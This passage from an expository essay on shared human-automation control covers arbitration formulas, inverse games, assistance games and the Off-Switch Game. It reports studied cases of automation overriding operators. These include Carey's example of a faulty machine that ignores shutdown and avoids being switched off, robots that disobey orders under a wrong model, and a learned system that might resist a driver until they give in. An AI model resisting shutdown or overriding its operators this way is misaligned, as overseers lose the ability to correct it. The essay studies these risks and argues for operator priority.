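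Something has to tell the automation when to soften or stiffen. A driver's own stiffness varies with grip, posture and the use of one hand or two, which is why the adaptive scheme in Izadi's experiment measured grip force. Liu, Tong and Zhang (2025), in *DTRT*, use the force that a person applies to a robot arm while the two move an object together. The person's share in the joint cost function is

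κ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α × force))

where α sets how quickly the share rises. The intention is that the robot leads when the person barely touches it and the person leads when guiding it around a hazard. As printed, though, the formula gives the person half the weight at zero force and more at any other, so the robot never leads by this measure. The formula also ignores direction, so a person who pushes the way the robot is already going gains as much weight as one who resists.

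A rule based on force favours people with strong arms. If α were 0.1 per newton, someone pushing with 30 newtons would get 95 per cent of the weight, while someone who could manage only 5 newtons would get 62 per cent, even if both were equally sure what they wanted. This is a serious drawback for assistive robots, whose users often have weak muscles. Designers could reduce it by measuring force relative to what each user can produce.

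### Learning when to give way

Izadi and Ghasemi also let the automation change its aim. Its cost function has separate weights for the paths to the right and left of the obstacle. A rule lowers the weight on the automation's preferred path in proportion to the torque between the driver and the automation, so that the preference disappears at 2 newton-metres. Because the rule uses only the present torque, the preference returns when the driver relaxes, and the driver may have to push again.

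Their main proposal replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. It builds on the idea that people who work together repeatedly settle into conventions, such as who leads in which situation. A neural network takes the car's state and both sides' stiffness as input and sets the automation's weights. It learns by trial and error from a reward that penalises the average of the two sides' costs, half the difference between them, and the torque.

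The first two penalties have equal weight, and when neither cost is negative, they add up to the larger cost. If one manoeuvre costs the driver 3 and the automation 6, while another costs each of them 5, the first has the lower total but the second receives the higher reward. The formula therefore contains a judgement about fairness between a person and a machine, and it isn't obvious that the machine's cost should count at all. In practice, the automation can easily lower its own cost by changing the weights that define it.

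In one simulation, the driver strongly preferred to pass an obstacle on the left and the automation strongly preferred the right, with equal stiffness. As the car approached the obstacle, the network moved the automation's weights towards the driver's preference. The torque fell to almost zero and the car passed safely on the left.

Only the automation adapts in this test, although the work is called co-adaptation. The simulated driver has fixed weights, so the network cannot lower the torque by resisting until the driver gives in, as a system rewarded for low conflict might do with a real person. Izadi and Ghasemi leave measuring drivers' weights and testing with people to future work.

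### Inferring the operator's objective

Goal yielding and learned handovers would be more practical if the automation could infer the operator's objective. Inverse optimal control looks for a cost function that would make a person's observed behaviour optimal. An inverse game does the same for two sides that act on one system, assuming that each makes its best response to the other.

This approach is circular, and *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024) compares the problem to the chicken and the egg. Engineers need the operator's cost function to design the automation, but the operator behaves differently once the automation is acting. A cost function measured during manual driving may therefore not fit assisted driving, and one measured with the current assistant may stop fitting as soon as engineers use it to improve the assistant.

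Varga's method repeats the measurement and the design while the machine is running. The program first estimates each side's gains from that side's recent inputs and the state of the machine. Older measurements gradually lose influence, so the estimate can follow a change in the person. The program then searches for cost weights that would make those gains a Nash equilibrium. Finally, it chooses new weights for the automation that minimise a third cost function, the global objective, given the person's expected response.

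Varga simulated a road-maintenance vehicle with a mounted arm. A modelled person controlled the arm and the automation steered the vehicle. Halfway through the two-minute run, the weight the person gave to the arm's main error dropped from 50 to 0.5, as might happen with fatigue or fog, and the corresponding gain fell from 3.16 to 0.72. The program redesigned the automation every second, and after the drop the automation supplied more of the control. The arm's tracking error was then about a tenth of what it was with fixed automation. The adaptive version also tracked more accurately in a first test with a person at a joystick, but Varga left to later work a study large enough for statistical analysis.

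Repeating the cycle resolves the circularity only to the extent that the model of the operator is accurate. The model assumes that the operator behaves optimally, and Varga notes that it doesn't allow for ordinary variability. Several sets of weights can also fit the same gains, so the program's starting values may influence which set it finds.

How the automation uses its findings depends on the global objective. In Varga's simulation, the person put less weight on the arm's error, and the program compensated because the global objective still gave weight to accuracy. This helps if the operator is tired, but if the operator has decided that a rough pass is good enough for this stretch of road, the program overrides that decision. Varga writes that the requirements behind the global objective may come from managers, customers or end users, who won't always agree.

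### Why the resting point misleads

Varga's method measures all errors from references the program already has, so it takes the target as given and estimates only how much the operator cares about each error. Inferring the target itself is harder. In the point-mass example, the person's target is 0, the automation's is 0.6, and the mass comes to rest at about 0.25. The person is still pushing towards 0 with a command of −1.8, so a program that uses only the position might wrongly estimate the person's target as 0.25.

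The program can use the push to infer the person's target only if it also has the person's gain. With the correct gain of 7.3, the inferred target is 0.25 − 1.8 ÷ 7.3, or about 0. With a gain of 4.2, it would be about −0.18, which is past the true target. A single resting point could result from a low gain and a distant target or from a high gain and a near one.

A second resting point makes it possible to calculate the person's gain and target. If the automation moves its own target from 0.6 to 0.3, the mass settles at about 0.125 and the person's command falls to −0.9. This change of 0.9 over a distance of 0.125 gives a gain of about 7.3 and a target of 0. The method works only if the person keeps the same gain throughout. Someone who relaxes when the resistance drops will produce different estimates.

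The mistake sometimes corrects itself. If the automation adopts 0.25 as its target, the mass moves to about 0.10, and if it then adopts 0.10, the mass moves to about 0.04. After a few rounds, the mass is close to where the person wanted it. But this works only if the automation acts on each estimate and then observes the result, which a program that learns from a stored record of assisted driving never does.

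The error is larger when the automation is stronger. With integral action, the automation brings the mass all the way to 0.6, and a program that measured only position would indicate perfect agreement between the operator and the automation. The mass also settles closer to the automation's target when the operator gives up, and the program would infer a new preference even though the operator may only be tired.

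### Automation that is uncertain about its objective

The methods described so far act on a best estimate. In an assistance game, the automation also accounts for its uncertainty. The person and the machine share a single payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine benefits from treating the person's actions as evidence about it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) describes a general version in which both can act at the same time and each can affect what the other observes. A shared steering wheel is similar, because the motor's torque changes what the driver feels.

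If the controller and the driver share a payoff, a conflict of objectives becomes a conflict of perception, which would end if the controller had full information about the driver's wishes. This method suits an assistant designed to serve the driver, but not the van's accelerator pedal, which would keep saving fuel for the owner even with that information.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference as a small assistance game in which a robot has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot doesn't know exactly how much the action is worth to the person, and switching off is worth zero.

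Suppose a robot arm is about to clear away a plate. Clearing it is worth 10 if the person has finished eating and −20 if not, and the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the person has finished. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, on average. Waiting for the person to allow or stop the action is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average if the person always decides correctly, because they stop the robot when they have not finished.

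Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person is rational, waiting for their decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a separate rule to obey, because the person's decision gives it information it lacks.

People make mistakes, however. If the person at the table decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so it beats acting at once only if *e* is below one third. If the robot is 99 per cent sure that the person has finished, the limit drops to about 2 per cent. A robot that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. When the robot's belief follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

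σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of correction

Responsiveness is how strongly, on average, the person's decision depends on the action's true value. A correction is any decision that overrules the robot's best guess. If someone presses the switch at random, responsiveness is zero, and waiting for their decision can only make the outcome worse on average.

The game leaves out losses from delay. In the first version of the plate example, waiting gains at most 4, so acting would be better if the delay loses more than that. A delay that matters little at a dinner table matters a great deal in a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

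Designers can make a robot defer more by making it more uncertain about what a person wants, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence about the person's preference justified. Beyond that point it achieved less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

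### Treating the designers' formula as evidence

The same idea applies to the reward function that designers write. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a machine should treat this function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the particular situations they had in mind. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The machine then infers which true objectives would have made that function a sensible choice.

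Suppose engineers tune a centreline formula on roads without cyclists. They may want the car to stay in the centre always, or only when no cyclist needs room. The formula works equally well on the test roads under both objectives, so their choosing it doesn't show which one they hold. When a cyclist appears, staying in the centre carries no penalty under the first objective and a penalty of, say, 10 under the second. Moving over carries a penalty of 1 under the first and none under the second. A cautious planner moves over because the worst-case penalty is 1 for moving over and 10 for staying.

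Testing in more varied environments would reduce the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method in which designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the rewards are combined as evidence about one objective. A reward written for a street with cyclists would distinguish between the two possibilities above.

The method fails when the proxy was already bad in the training environment, as the health-cost score was. Spending underestimated Black patients' needs in the data that trained the algorithm, so a program built to assume that its designers had chosen well for those data would have inferred the wrong objective. The true objective must also be among those the machine considers. If its model of the road has no feature for cyclists, greater caution will not make it leave them room.

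### When the model itself is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how an error in the model can remove the incentive to defer. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a form of assistance game. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between two paths. One is always worth 1, and the other is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the person knows. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the second path at 2 or 54 instead.

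The faulty machine is still uncertain about the person's fact and assigns it the right odds. But both of its possible values are higher than 1, so it takes the second path whatever the person tells it. In 5 per cent of cases the person loses 50, and no gains elsewhere in the game can make up for that. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the machine calculates a higher payoff from ignoring it.

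If programmers instead build in shutdown as a fixed response, the person can get an average of 0.9 from the same game. In nine cases out of ten the machine works and the person gets 1, and in the tenth the person shuts down the faulty machine before it does harm. The protection then depends on one small module that engineers can check, rather than on the whole model of the person's wishes. But Carey also shows that a faulty machine will avoid the situation in which it can be shut down, if it is able to.

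*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines less extreme errors in a robot's model of a person's preferences. The person gives a series of orders, some of which may be poor, and the robot can follow each order or act on its own estimate of what the person prefers. With a correct model, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. If the model lacks a feature the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features do much less harm and make the robot more obedient.

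Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to detect the problem. It obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain. If too many are unexplained, it keeps obeying. This check would help the robot arm that misread a push meant to keep a mug upright, as would the confidence estimate that Bobu and colleagues proposed for it.

### The case for operator priority

None of these methods determines whose objective should count. Milli and colleagues found that automation with an incomplete model can do worse by acting on its own judgement than by obeying. Every model of driving is incomplete, so their results support giving the operator priority by default. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, although in the long run a robot with a good model should decide when to follow orders.

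People also seem to like being in charge. Dincer, Al-Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human–Robot Interaction*, had 20 people move an object together with a robot. In one version, a trained classifier detected when the person had changed the plan, and the robot then adapted. Task performance was best in this version, but participants preferred a passive robot that always followed them. Their preference is a good reason to let operators lead when only their own time is at stake. Because they were moving objects in a laboratory, it is weaker evidence about tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone.

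Giving the operator priority also has a practical advantage, because operators can reverse a bad choice as soon as they notice it. If the automation has priority and its cost function is wrong, the operator may have to put up with the same mistake every day until the manufacturer corrects it.

### Operators who cannot judge the situation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler to nursery without an adult. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since the toddler couldn't recognise a fault or respond to one. They add that this reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. The distinction matters for shared control because sensors measure movement far more easily than judgement. A wheelchair user with a tremor may produce erratic inputs but know exactly where to go, and a drunk driver may hold the wheel firmly despite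 impaired judgement.

Even a good detector of impairment would often be wrong when it flags a driver. Suppose one drive in a thousand involves an impaired driver, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of sober drivers. It would flag more than ten sober drivers for every impaired one. Taking all control away from everyone it flags would be hard to justify. A milder response, such as lowering the top speed or offering to stop somewhere safe, inconveniences a sober driver only slightly and still protects an impaired one.

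Designers can also require some competence to operate an important control. Milli and colleagues argue that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual by accident. A switch that needs two deliberate steps would stop most accidental presses without the car having to estimate who is pressing it. The steps would have to be quick enough for an emergency and possible for people with disabilities to perform.

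### Firm limits when others are at risk

A cyclist has no part in the negotiation between driver and assistant. If the driver and the assistant both aimed to pass the cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, every measure of conflict between them would be zero. An assistance game wouldn't protect the cyclist either unless the shared payoff included the cyclist's safety, which a driver in a hurry may leave out.

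The main case for firm limits, such as a limit on how close a car may pass, is that they don't require the automation to infer anyone's wishes and they apply equally to a mistaken driver and a mistaken controller. Unlike a heavy penalty, a firm limit can't be outweighed by other terms in the formula. In BRACE's reward, for example, enough progress towards a goal makes up for a collision. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues for ranking objectives instead of combining them in a single reward, so that the system uses its task reward only to choose among the actions that the safety objectives allow. The argument rests on a proof that no single reward can satisfy a standard set of requirements for accepting shutdown and correction across all the problems the paper considers.

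Ranking gives the first objective complete priority, even when it is wrong. A car that must always keep a metre and a half from cyclists might not be able to avoid a child who runs into the road on the other side. Limits also depend on sensors and forecasts, as the A320's angle-of-attack protection did at Bilbao. The filter tested on the simulated F-16 held back useful as well as harmful assistance. Designers therefore have good reason to set few firm limits, base them on quantities that sensors measure well, and tell operators in advance when they apply.

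Neither the driver nor the automation is well placed to choose the limits. A public authority has a better claim than the car's owner when strangers bear the risk. If the risk is mainly to the owner's budget, as with the van's fuel, the limits are a matter for the owner and the driver's employment terms.

### Wishes of the moment

An operator may also want something different from what they usually want. Suppose a driver normally leaves a gap two car lengths longer than the assistant would, but tailgates one morning when late for work. A goal-yielding assistant would adapt to the new wish within seconds. An assistant that had learned the driver's preferences over months of driving would resist it, because the driver doesn't usually want to tailgate.

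Milli and colleagues lend some support to the second assistant because a person's orders can differ from their underlying preferences, and a good model can average out the mistakes. But the model treats departures from the average as noise, and the driver may have a reason that isn't in the records, such as a sick passenger. The months of driving are also imperfect evidence of a settled preference if the assistant was influencing the driver's habits during them.

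Drivers could settle some of these conflicts in advance. A driver might set a minimum following distance while parked, which the car would then enforce and the driver could change only when the car was stationary. Drivers would find this limit easier to accept than one imposed by the manufacturer, because they had chosen it themselves after some thought. The method would suit limits on following distance or top speed, where refusing a driver's command rarely creates danger, but not evasive steering, because drivers always decide to swerve in the moment and may be reacting to a hazard the car has not detected.
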